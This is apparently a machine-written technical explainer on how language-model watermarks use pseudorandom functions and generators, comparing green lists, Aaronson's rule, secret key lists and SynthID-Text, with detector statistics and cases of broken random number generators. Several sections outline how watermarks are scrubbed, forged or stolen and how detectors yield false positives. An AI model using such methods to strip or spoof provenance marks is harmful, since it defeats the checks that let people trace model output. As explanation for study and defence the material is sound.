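# Attacks on the pseudorandomness behind language model watermarking and sampling

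## How random numbers choose a model's words, and what a watermark must guarantee

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider of a language model leaves in the model's output so that someone with a secret key can later test whether a passage probably came from that model. It adds no hidden characters. Language models ordinarily use random numbers to choose words, and the provider creates the pattern in those choices through the same numbers. The watermark's security therefore depends heavily on how the provider generates the numbers and on who can predict or recognise them. Cryptographers have studied this problem for decades under the name of pseudorandomness.

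Without a watermark, a teacher or editor has to rely on software that guesses from style. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, pointed out that such tools have no formal guarantee, that simple tricks in the prompt fool them, and that they falsely accuse non-native writers of English more often. With a watermark, one can calculate the false positive rate (the share of unwatermarked texts that the test flags) in advance, though only under an assumption about who wrote the text.

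### From probabilities to words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example prompt "The capital of Germany is". Software converts the prompt into five numbers, one for each token: 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. The model uses these numbers to compute a score for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

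Christ and colleagues define a language model as a deterministic algorithm, so the same prompt and preceding tokens always give the same probabilities for the next token. Randomness enters during sampling, when the software draws one token according to those probabilities. It appends the token, runs the model again, and repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

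Suppose a model is completing "The weather today was cold and…", a sentence from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), and gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4. The software draws a number *u* that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If *u* is at most 0.6, it writes "grey", and otherwise it writes "overcast". For example, 0.37 gives "grey" and 0.81 gives "overcast". Over many draws, "grey" comes up about six times in ten, because six tenths of the interval lies below 0.6.

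With thousands of candidate tokens, the software can divide the same interval into thousands of segments, each as long as one token's probability, and choose the token whose segment contains *u*. Theorists often prefer to reduce the problem to choices between two options. Christ and colleagues write each of GPT-4's 100,277 tokens as a string of about 17 bits and use a new random number to determine each bit in turn, so the two-word rule works for a vocabulary of any size.

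### Generators, seeds and pseudorandom functions

A computer can take random numbers from physical sources, such as the thermal noise in a resistor or the timing of radioactive decay. Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone (1996), in *Pseudorandom Bits and Sequences*, call this inefficient in most practical environments. The usual substitute is a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short, truly random string of bits, the seed, into a much longer sequence that looks random. The *DRBG* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the seed as a secret value. The generator computes each output from stored values called its state, which the seed initially sets. Anyone who learns a later state can compute every output that follows until fresh randomness is added.

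A linear congruential generator is one of the simplest of these algorithms. It multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third, so *x*ₙ = (*a*·*x*ₙ₋₁ + *b*) mod *m*. With *a* = 5, *b* = 3, *m* = 16 and a seed of 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on. Dividing these by 16 gives 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5, 0.6875 and 0.625, which in the weather sentence would select "grey" three times and then "overcast" twice. This small version is obviously flawed because even and odd numbers alternate. Larger versions pass the common statistical tests and are widely used in simulations, but Menezes and colleagues call them entirely insecure for cryptography, because someone who has part of the output can reconstruct the rest without knowing the three constants.

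A cryptographically secure generator must meet a harder standard, the next-bit test. An opponent sees the output up to some point and tries to guess the following bit. The generator passes if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input, guesses right noticeably more than half the time. Menezes and colleagues report that a generator passes this test if and only if it passes every efficient statistical test. Proofs that a particular generator passes may rely on a plausible but unproved assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring large integers. A good algorithm also cannot make up for a short seed. If someone expands a 16-bit secret into a 56-bit key by a public formula, an opponent needs on average only 2^15 guesses (about 33,000) to find the key, compared with 2^55 for a truly random key.

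A generator produces its numbers in order, but a watermark has to look numbers up out of order, so it uses a pseudorandom function. This function takes a key and an input and returns an output that looks random to anyone without the key. The same key and input always give the same output. The textbook chapter *Pseudorandom Functions* describes it as random access to an enormous pseudorandom string. The input is a position in the string, and the function computes the entry there without writing out the rest. The function is secure if an opponent who can submit inputs and see the outputs has no efficient way to tell whether they come from the function, under a hidden key, or from a fixed table of truly random entries.

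The standard example is the cipher AES. No one has proved its security from a simpler assumption. Cryptographers trust it because they have studied it intensely since its publication in 1998 and found only attacks that are slightly faster than trying every key. With a 128-bit key, such attacks take roughly 2^128 steps, which is called 128 bits of security and is the usual target in cryptography.

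### The working parts of a watermark

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) gives a general template in which the provider replaces some of the randomness in the generating algorithm with values that have a hidden structure, and designs the algorithm so that a detector can estimate those values from the finished text. For language models this usually takes four parts. The key is a secret string that the provider draws at random. The seed context is the preceding tokens that a pseudorandom function combines with the key at each step. The selection rule turns the function's output into a token, for instance by comparing *u* with 0.6. The detector recomputes the outputs from the key and the text and checks whether the words fit them. Raschka describes the generating side as a process in which the key and recent tokens yield a seed, the seed yields scores for the candidate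 tokens, and the draw is biased towards candidates with favourable scores.

Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random place, instead of rolling a die. The game feels the same to the players, but someone with a record of the moves could later work out that they probably came from pi. Unlike the digits of pi, which anyone can look up, a watermark's key has to stay secret.

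The difference between a generator and a pseudorandom function matters for detection. People often want to test a paragraph from the middle of an essay. With a generator, they would have to know how many numbers the provider had drawn since the seed. With a pseudorandom function, they can recompute *u* for each word from the tokens before it.

They still lack the prompt, so they cannot know that "grey" had a probability of 0.6. Christ and colleagues show that a simple score works without this probability. For each choice, the detector adds ln(1/*u*) if the text has "grey" and ln(1/(1 − *u*)) if it has "overcast". In text by a writer without the key, *u* is unrelated to the words, and the score averages exactly 1 per choice. In watermarked text, "grey" tends to appear when *u* is small and "overcast" when it is large, so the score tends to be higher for either word. Its average is 1 + *H*·ln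 2, where *H* measures how uncertain the choice was, which gives 1.67 for the weather sentence. A hundred such choices would total about 167 in watermarked text and 100 in other text, and chance moves the latter by only about 10 in either direction.

### Why exact text leaves little room

The quantity *H* is the entropy of the choice, the average number of random bits that it takes to make it. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4,

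*H* = 0.6·log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4·log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits,

which is close to the full bit of a fair coin. At 0.99 and 0.01 it drops to 0.08 bits, and the average score in watermarked text drops with it, from 1.67 to 1.06. When one token is certain the entropy is zero, every value of *u* leads to the same word, and the detector has nothing to find.

Much useful text is of this kind. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Newton's most famous work that has reached "Principia" can only continue with "Mathematica". Likewise, "2 + 2 =" has one clear best next token. Code often has to be exact, so it generally carries less of a watermark than prose, although comments leave some freedom. If a person asks a model to correct only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can appear only in the corrections, and there may be too few of them to detect it.

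Christ and colleagues use the empirical entropy of each response, because an average over everything a model might write can mislead. Empirical entropy is −log₂ of the probability that the model would produce exactly that response. If a model answers a prompt half the time with one fixed refusal and half the time with a free essay, the average entropy is high, but the refusal has an empirical entropy of only one bit, and no detector could reliably recognise it. Their completeness property therefore guarantees detection only for responses whose empirical entropy exceeds a stated threshold. They also prove that any watermark nobody can notice without the key must leave low-entropy responses unmarked. If the model has only one possible answer to a prompt, for example, any change to that answer reveals the watermark.

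### What an attacker knows and wants

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cryptographic system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Watermarking research follows the same rule. In the definitions of Christ and colleagues, the opponent may even query the unwatermarked model for comparison, but does not have the key. The rule is practical because a provider can replace a leaked key but cannot make a published method secret again.

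Attackers may want to remove a watermark or forge one. Removal, which some papers call "scrubbing", means changing the text until the detector misses the watermark. A student might do this to hand in a chatbot's essay. Forgery, or "spoofing", means producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) gives the example of someone who puts a company's watermark on harmful content to frame the company. Watermark stealing means learning the watermark's hidden biases by studying watermarked text, and it can help with either attack.

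### Four guarantees and their opponents

Undetectability concerns an opponent who has no key and wants to know whether the watermark is there at all. This person runs a distinguisher, a test for telling watermarked from ordinary output, and may send as many prompts as the test has time for, choosing each in the light of earlier answers. For every efficient distinguisher *D*, the definition by Christ and colleagues requires

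|Pr[*D* outputs 1 on the ordinary model] − Pr[*D* outputs 1 on the watermarked model]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ is the security parameter, which in their construction is the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. An undetectable watermark also can't be stolen efficiently from the text alone, because any efficient method that found the hidden preferences could also tell watermarked text from ordinary text.

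Providers benefit from this property because it protects the quality of their text. Christ and Gunn argue that if the watermark made the text worse by any measure a computer can evaluate efficiently, that measure would distinguish watermarked text from unwatermarked text. They also grant that a watermark may not need to meet such a strict standard, since some noticeable changes could be harmless.

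A weaker requirement is that the watermark be distortion-free, meaning that it leaves the output probabilities unchanged on average over keys. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) states that every undetectable watermark is distortion-free. Strictly, this holds only for distortion that an efficient test could pick up, since undetectability limits only efficient tests. A distortion-free watermark can still be detectable. In an example from Christ and Gunn, a provider stores one list of random numbers and uses it for every response. Any single response has exactly the right distribution, but the first word of every response is biased in the same way, and a user who looks at many responses can notice.

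Soundness protects people from false accusation. It requires that if a text is fixed before the key is drawn at random, the detector has only a negligible probability of flagging it. The order matters because it makes the text independent of the key. Lin and colleagues spell out that the writer therefore cannot have seen the key, seen any watermarked text (which depends on the key), or tested drafts on the detector. Under these conditions the guarantee is very strong, and existing schemes typically achieve it even against unlimited computing power. It does not apply if any of the conditions fails.

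A false positive rate calculated from soundness applies only to writers who have had no contact with the model's output, which excludes many honest people. A student who reads a chatbot's answer and then writes an essay in different words has seen watermarked text. Lin and colleagues add that as such text spreads, even fully human writing may become correlated with somebody's key. A teacher or a court would be wrong to apply the rate to these other writers without further evidence.

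The attacker in the definition of robustness has far more access. Lin and colleagues let this attacker collect watermarked responses to any prompts and submit candidate texts to the detector, or hold the detection key if the provider publishes it. The watermark is robust if the attacker still cannot efficiently produce a text that is close to one of the responses but escapes detection. Closeness is often measured by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ, and two texts count as close if they differ in at most a fixed fraction of positions. Some results assume a weaker attacker. The guarantee that Christ and Gunn proved in 2024 covers random substitutions and deletions, which are easier to withstand than edits chosen by someone who has studied the model's output.

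Unforgeability covers a case that soundness does not. The attacker has the same access as in robustness, but tries to produce a text that the detector flags even though it is far from every response the attacker has seen. The rule for ordinary digital signatures is stricter, since nobody without the signing key should be able to produce a valid signature for any new message. A watermark cannot adopt that rule, because a robust detector should flag a lightly edited response, which is a new message. Lin and colleagues therefore combine robustness and unforgeability by requiring the detector to flag a text if and only if it is close to something the model wrote for that attacker. This requirement depends heavily on how closeness is defined, and they doubt that any single definition could settle every dispute about who is responsible for an edited text.

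## How a secret key replaces chance in choosing words

Four published designs let a provider tie a model's choice of words to a secret key. None requires retraining the model. Each changes only how the software picks the next token from the scores the model computes.

### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) divides the vocabulary anew before each token into a "green" list, which the watermark favours, and a "red" list. A hash function turns the preceding token into a random-looking number. This number seeds a random number generator, which assigns a fraction γ of the vocabulary, for instance half, to the green list. This basic form has no secret, so anyone who knows the hash function can rebuild the lists. For a private watermark, the provider instead uses a pseudorandom function such as AES, with a secret key and the last few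 tokens as inputs.

The first version of the rule forbids red tokens. People who don't know the lists would use a red token about half the time, so a 16-token text would have no red tokens by chance about once in 65,536 cases. However, the rule damages the text. For example, the model could not write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" was red.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore prefer a softer rule, which adds a bonus δ to the score (the logit) of every green token. If *l*ₖ is the logit of token *k*, and *c*ₖ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, the new probability is

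*p̂*ₖ = exp(*l*ₖ + δ·*c*ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ + δ·*c*ᵢ).

Setting δ = 2, a common choice in their experiments, multiplies each green token's weight by about 7.4 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. In the weather sentence, where "grey" had a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, "overcast" rises to 0.83 if it alone is green. The probability of a nearly certain word changes little. If "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 and is red while every alternative is green, its probability falls only to 0.93.

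The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the lists from the text and counts the green tokens. Among *T* tokens by a writer who doesn't know the lists, about γ*T* should be green, and the detector expresses any surplus as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above that average:

z = (green count − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones and γ is 0.5. Unwatermarked text would average about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. The p-value, which is the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least this high, is about 1 in 90,000 according to the bell curve.

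At this threshold, about 1 in 90,000 human texts is flagged, so a platform that checked nine million of them would flag about a hundred. That rate is not the chance that a human wrote a particular flagged essay. To estimate that chance, a teacher would also have to know roughly what share of all the essays carry the watermark.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the rule on OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, with about 500 texts of 200 tokens each. At a threshold of z = 4, the detector caught 98.4 per cent of the watermarked texts and flagged no unwatermarked ones. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy. In some, the model had reproduced a memorised news story almost word for word, so the green list could not affect its choice of words. The lack of false positives is only weak evidence for the formula's predicted rate of about one in 30,000, because a test on 500 texts would probably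 find none even if the true rate were several times higher.

### The largest random number wins

A green list changes how often the model uses each word, even on average over all possible keys. In the weather sentence with δ = 2, "grey" has a probability of 0.92 if it alone is green, 0.17 if "overcast" alone is green, and 0.6 if both have the same colour. When half the vocabulary is green, the average probability of "grey" is 0.57 instead of the original 0.6. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, remarked that green lists leave the average unchanged, but this example contradicts that.

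The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked on a different approach at OpenAI in 2022. His *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* describes replacing the random draw with a pseudorandom function that secretly raises a score, which the holder of the key can compute later. For every candidate token *v*, the function turns the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate into a number *r*ᵥ between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest *r*ᵥ^(1/*p*ᵥ), where *p*ᵥ is the model's probability for that token.

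If all candidates are equally probable, the software picks the one with the largest *r*. Otherwise, the exponent lowers the scores of improbable tokens more, because a number below 1 shrinks when it is raised to a high power. Suppose that "grey" and "overcast" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and *r* values of 0.5 and 0.7. Then "grey" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), about 0.31, and "overcast" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), about 0.41. The software picks "overcast", although the model gave it a lower probability.

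Over many random numbers, the rule still gives each word exactly its original probability. The rule chooses "overcast" when *r*₂^(1/0.4) is larger than *r*₁^(1/0.6), which is the same as *r*₂ > *r*₁^(2/3). Since *r*₂ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1 − *r*₁^(2/3) for any given *r*₁. Averaged over all values of *r*₁, this probability is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the original probability of "overcast".

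Fernandez and colleagues give a proof for any number of tokens. The token with the largest *r*ᵥ^(1/*p*ᵥ) also has the smallest −ln(*r*ᵥ)/*p*ᵥ. If *r*ᵥ is uniformly random, this quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at random, on average *p*ᵥ times per minute. Among several such events, the probability that a given one happens first equals its share of the total rate. The rates are probabilities and add up to 1, so token *v* is chosen with probability *p*ᵥ. Taking another logarithm turns the rule into "pick the largest ln *p*ᵥ + *G*ᵥ", where *G*ᵥ is random noise with a Gumbel distribution. Later papers therefore call the method Gumbel sampling, and Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, calls it the "Gumbel Softmax Scheme".

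The detector recomputes *r* for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − *r*). As with the score from Christ and colleagues, each term averages 1 in text written without the key and more in watermarked text, where the tokens tend to have large values of *r*. A formula from Fernandez and colleagues gives an average of about 1.49 for choices like the one in the weather sentence. Two hundred such choices would total about 298, while 200 tokens of other text would total about 200, typically varying by about 14 in either direction by chance.

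In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson said that the number of tokens needed for detection grows with log(1/α)/*H*², where α is the acceptable error rate and *H* is the average entropy per token. Halving the entropy quadruples the amount of text needed, while lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. At the time, the scheme scored groups of five tokens, so each choice depended on the four tokens before it.

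The key and the text so far determine every *r*, so the choice of words is no longer random. *Mark My Words* (2023), a comparison of watermarking schemes, points out that with a given key, the same prompt always produces the same response. A user who asked the chatbot to try again would get an identical answer.

### A secret list of numbers

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, replaced the seed context with a long list of random numbers that the provider draws in advance and shares only with the detector. The first token of a response uses one entry in the list, and each later token uses the next entry, starting again from the top when the list runs out. Any selection rule that preserves the model's probabilities can turn an entry into a token. The version that worked best in their tests uses Aaronson's rule, and each of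 its entries is a set of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary.

Each response starts at a random place in the list, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Because nothing else is random, a list with *n* entries allows at most *n* different responses to one prompt.

A response can start at any point in the list, and the user may have deleted or added words since, so the detector compares every block of *k* consecutive tokens in the text with every block of *k* entries in the list. It computes an alignment cost for each pair, which is low if the entries would tend to select those tokens. The most robust versions also allow for missing and extra tokens, as a spelling checker does when it matches a misspelt word to the right one. The text's score is the lowest cost found, so a single well-preserved block in a long document can be enough to detect the watermark. The search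 is slow, and its running time grows with *m*·*n*·*k*² for a text of *m* tokens.

To get a p-value, the detector repeats the comparison with new random lists that played no part in any response. With 999 of them, the p-value is

(1 + number of new lists that fit at least as well as the real one) / 1,000.

If the text is unrelated to the real list, that list is one of 1,000 random lists and is equally likely to have any rank among them. This is true of every text, however repetitive. But with 999 new lists, the p-value cannot be lower than 1 in 1,000, and reaching 1 in 90,000 would take about 90,000 lists.

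With OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect passages of 35 tokens at p ≤ 0.01 even after replacing, inserting or deleting 40 to 50 per cent of the tokens at random. They got much weaker results with Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions. Its responses had a median length of about 100 tokens, and only about a quarter of them reached p ≤ 0.01. They attribute this to the lower entropy of the responses. The Alpaca result is the better guide to chatbots, which also follow instructions. A threshold of 0.01 is lenient, because it falsely flags one human text in a hundred.

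### A tournament between candidate words

Google uses a fourth design, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a knockout tournament. At each step the software computes a seed from the key and the last four tokens. Functions *g*₁, *g*₂, … *g*ₘ then use this seed to give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking 0 or 1, called a g-value, for each round.

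In a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher *g*₁ wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The software then pairs the four winners and compares them using *g*₂, compares the last two using *g*₃, and outputs the winner as the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, or layers, which would take more than a billion candidates for every token. Software can avoid drawing these candidates by directly computing how each layer changes the probabilities. If *G* is the combined probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1, a layer multiplies the probability of each of these tokens by 2 − *G* and that of every other token by 1 − *G*. In the weather sentence, if only "overcast" has a g-value of 1, then *G* is 0.4 and the probability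 of "grey" drops from 0.6 to 0.36. If only "grey" has a 1, its probability rises to 0.84. If both words have a 0 or both have a 1, nothing changes. These four cases are equally likely, so the average for "grey" is (0.36 + 0.84 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.6, the model's own probability.

This balance requires exactly two competitors in each match. With more, the watermark becomes easier to detect but changes the probabilities, and Dathathri and colleagues offer that as a separate setting. Unlike Aaronson's rule, the tournament uses truly random candidate draws and coin tosses, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

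The theory behind the design assumes that the hash function used to generate the seeds and g-values is a pseudorandom function. In the notes to its reference code, Google DeepMind warns that the code's hash function is not guaranteed to be cryptographically secure and that the code is not meant for production systems.

Dathathri and colleagues tested the published design's effect on quality in a live experiment on about 20 million Gemini responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 per cent between watermarked and ordinary responses, and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that users don't find individual answers worse. The experiment didn't measure whether different answers to the same question become more alike, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the setting they use somewhat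 reduces the variety among such answers.

### Two ways to score a tournament

The simplest detector for SynthID-Text averages the g-values of all tokens over all layers. The average should be about 0.5 in unwatermarked text and higher in watermarked text. Each layer uses up some of the entropy, so later layers contribute less. In the weather sentence, the chosen word's average g-value is 0.62 in the first layer and about 0.606 in the second, compared with 0.5 without a watermark. With many layers, the last ones contribute mostly noise. Omidi, Dong and Wang proved in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that the plain average is inherently vulnerable to an increase in the number of layers.

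A weighted mean counts the early layers more. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) used weights that fall steadily from the first layer to the last in *TextSeal*, a Meta paper on a rival watermark. Since each g-value in unwatermarked text is effectively a coin toss, they could calculate the weighted score's average and spread in advance and use them to convert the score into a z-score and a p-value, as with green lists.

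Dathathri and colleagues also propose a Bayesian detector, which they use for their main results. It learns from samples of watermarked and unwatermarked text how much weight to give each g-value, then estimates the probability that a new text carries the watermark. That probability is closer to what a teacher wants to know than a p-value is, and they report that the detector performs better than the simpler scores.

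Sander and colleagues refused to use the trained detector, mainly because nobody can set its threshold to guarantee, for example, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. Its estimates also depend on the training texts, and in their tests it became much less accurate on other kinds of text. Searching a long document for watermarked passages involves thousands of separate tests, and correcting for so many chances of error requires exact p-values, which a trained detector doesn't supply. They add that a trained detector is harder to audit and to defend in a legal dispute than a formula.

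Dathathri and colleagues set their threshold by scoring human answers to questions from an online forum and choosing the value that 1 per cent of the answers exceeded. This is reasonable for sorting large amounts of similar text, but a sample of about 10,000 answers cannot establish a false positive rate of one in 100,000, and the threshold may not be right for school essays or legal letters. The objection from Sander and colleagues is convincing when the aim is to accuse an individual. But it also limits what their own comparison can prove. They report that TextSeal is easier to detect than SynthID-Text, but they ran SynthID-Text with 10 layers in their main tests and without its trained detector, so they did not test it at its strongest.

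### What "distortion-free" promises

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) writes the distortion-free requirement as a formula. For every prompt *x* and response *y*,

average over keys of *P*(*y* | *x*, key) = *P*_model(*y* | *x*).

The 40 per cent chance of "overcast" is an average over all the keys that the provider might have drawn, but users only see the effects of the key in use. Suppose that this key and the context "today was cold and" give the numbers 0.5 and 0.7 from the earlier example. The same key and context always give the same numbers, so under Aaronson's rule everyone whose text reaches these words with the same probabilities will get "overcast". A person who asked for the sentence a thousand times would see "overcast" every time, instead of the roughly 400 times expected from the model's probabilities. Under a different key, the word might always be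 "grey".

The problem can appear within a single text if a context repeats. The numbers are then the same, so the software tends to pick the same token again, which makes the next context more likely to repeat too. In the worst case, the text gets stuck in a loop. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the bias clearly noticeable for prompts such as "Give me a list of 20 movies", where the same short phrases appear in every line.

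Dathathri and colleagues therefore distinguish several strengths of this guarantee. The weakest is that a single token has the right probability on average over seeds. Aaronson's rule and the two-competitor tournament both achieve this. A stronger guarantee covers a whole response, and still stronger ones cover several responses together. To cover a whole response, SynthID-Text masks repeated contexts. It records every four-token context it has used in the current response, and when one recurs, it draws the next token with ordinary randomness and adds no watermark.

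A provider could extend this memory over many responses, but that would take more computation and weaken the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues mostly limit it to one response, so different responses can still share the same biases. Watermark stealing exploits these shared biases. Providers can reduce the repetition by changing the key from time to time, and TextSeal switches at random between two keys during generation. Undetectability is a much stricter requirement, which schemes based on pseudorandom codes are designed to meet.

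The weaker guarantee may be enough for individual answers. Fernandez and colleagues ran LLaMA models on six benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. When the seed came from one preceding token, the version with 7 billion parameters averaged 20.5 per cent both without a watermark and with Aaronson's rule, and 19.1 per cent with a green list. With 30 billion parameters, the green list lowered the average by 0.4 points. In 2026, Sander and colleagues tested a newer model, Qwen 3.5-27B, on twelve benchmarks and found no significant overall difference with TextSeal. Scores on coding problems fell slightly, and on one coding benchmark the extra failures all came from a missing import line.

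### Repeated phrases and false accusations

Repetition can also cause a detector to flag human-written text as watermarked. The z-score formula assumes that each token has an independent chance of being green. But if the green list depends on the preceding token, "Obama" after "Barack" is green every time or red every time.

Suppose a person writes a 200-token article that mentions "Barack Obama" 20 times and otherwise repeats nothing. For half of all keys, "Obama" is green after "Barack", so all 20 of those tokens are green instead of the 10 expected by chance. The article then needs only 110 green tokens among the other 180 to reach the 130 from the earlier example. Counting the keys that make "Obama" red as well, about one key in 1,100 gives the article at least 130 green tokens. The formula would still give 1 in 90,000.

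Fernandez and colleagues showed that such errors are common in real text. Earlier studies had checked false positives on only about 500 texts. Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages, each with ten keys, which gave a million results for every setting. The detectors based on z-scores flagged far more passages than the formulas predicted, both for green lists and for Aaronson's rule. One passage about a genus of insects, which no model had written, had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because of repeated formatting tokens. A longer seed context helps because longer phrases repeat less often, but it would have to be much longer than eight tokens, which would make the watermark easier to remove by editing.

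The first part of their repair replaces the bell curve, which is only an approximation, with the exact distribution of the score. For green lists, this is the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. It gives a probability of about 1 in 75,000 for the text with 130 green tokens, slightly higher than the bell curve's estimate. For Aaronson's rule, it is the gamma distribution.

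The more important change is to stop counting repeats. A detector can score a token only the first time its context appears, or it can score each combination of context and token once. Under the second method, "Barack Obama" and "Barack was" both count, but a second "Barack Obama" does not. Fernandez and colleagues preferred the second method because it leaves more tokens to test and so catches more watermarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested ignoring repeats but had not measured the effect. With both changes, the measured false positive rates matched the predicted ones for every setting that used a seed context. Sander and colleagues also left out repeats, and on a million Wikipedia passages their false positive rate never exceeded the predicted one.

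The corrected p-value is still an average over keys. A provider uses one key, and under that key a detector with a fixed formula always gives the same text the same result. If a widely quoted passage happens to score high under that key, every document that consists largely of that passage may be flagged. A school that tests thirty essays containing the same long quotation cannot treat the results as thirty independent pieces of evidence.

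| Design | Where the random numbers come from | Does it change the probabilities? | How the detector scores a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | Preceding token or tokens, plus a key in the private version | Yes, even on average over keys | Number of green tokens, as a z-score or an exact binomial p-value |
| Largest *r*^(1/*p*) (Aaronson) | Key and preceding tokens | Not for a single token on average; repeated contexts cause bias | Sum of −ln(1 − *r*), with a gamma p-value |
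| Secret list (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Place in a fixed list, from a random start | Not within one response on average, if it is no longer than the list | Best alignment with the list, compared with new random lists |
| SynthID-Text (Dathathri and colleagues) | Key and last four tokens | Not within one response on average, with two competitors and masking | Mean or weighted mean of g-values, or a trained Bayesian detector |

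## Predictable and compromised random number generators

A watermark needs numbers that an attacker can neither predict nor control. In cryptographic systems, attackers have worked out a generator's next numbers from its earlier ones, guessed a badly chosen seed, and replaced a sound generator with their own. Each failure needs a different remedy, but recent papers on language models have tended to confuse the three.

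### Three failures in cryptography

The Mersenne Twister is the default generator in Python, PHP, Ruby and many other programs. It is fast, and its sequence repeats only after 2^19937 − 1 steps. Its state consists of 624 32-bit numbers, and each output is one of these numbers scrambled by a fixed, reversible formula. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs can therefore reconstruct the state and compute every later output. In *Attacking a random number generator* (2020), a demonstration by the security company SCHUTZWERK, this took less than ten seconds on a laptop. The example is a website that uses the generator to create session codes, which identify logged-in users. An attacker could collect codes by logging in repeatedly, predict the next ones, and take over other users' sessions.

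The Linux distribution Debian accidentally made the seeds of its users' encryption keys easy to guess. In 2006, a maintainer removed some code from Debian's version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because a debugging tool had flagged it. After that, almost the only part of the seed that varied was the process number, which the operating system assigns to each running program and which had at most 32,768 values. For a given type of computer and key, there were only about that many possible keys, so anyone could compute them all in advance. Each key still looked random by itself. The developer Luciano Bello discovered the error in 2008, and Debian told its users to replace every key they had made with the faulty versions.

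The best-known case of a compromised generator is Dual EC DRBG. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) recounts how the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, pushed to include it in an official standard. Researchers had raised doubts by 2005, before the final version came out, but the company RSA still made the generator the default in its BSAFE encryption library. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed Bullrun, an NSA programme to weaken encryption standards.

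Dual EC uses two fixed public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. From its state *s*, it computes *sQ* for the output and *sP* for the next state. Computing *sP* from *sQ* should be infeasible. But someone who chose the points so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept *d* secret, can guess the few bits of *sQ* that the output omits, then multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *sP*. That person can predict all later numbers and may be able to decrypt messages that depend on them, while the generator remains hard for everyone else to predict.

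### Which generators language models use

*Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states that the Mersenne Twister is still the default random number generator in PyTorch, Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, four common tools for running language models. The developers' documentation contradicts this for graphics cards, where large models usually run.

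PyTorch (2020) listed two generators, the Mersenne Twister for ordinary processors and Philox for NVIDIA graphics cards. According to PyTorch's current *Generator* documentation, its built-in random functions still use Philox on those cards. On NVIDIA cards, vLLM samples with code from either PyTorch or FlashInfer, a library of fast graphics card routines that also uses Philox. A sampler in NVIDIA's TensorRT Edge-LLM library takes a Philox seed. On most ordinary processors, vLLM uses a different fast generator, SplitMix64, and gets only the seeds from PyTorch.

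Philox counts upwards and scrambles each count with a simplified cipher. Dahiya and colleagues note that its designers weakened the cipher to make it faster. The attack that reconstructs the Mersenne Twister's state from 624 outputs doesn't work on Philox, because Philox's outputs are not transformed pieces of a long stored state. But this doesn't make Philox secure, and PyTorch's developers consider neither of the library's two generators suitable for cryptography.

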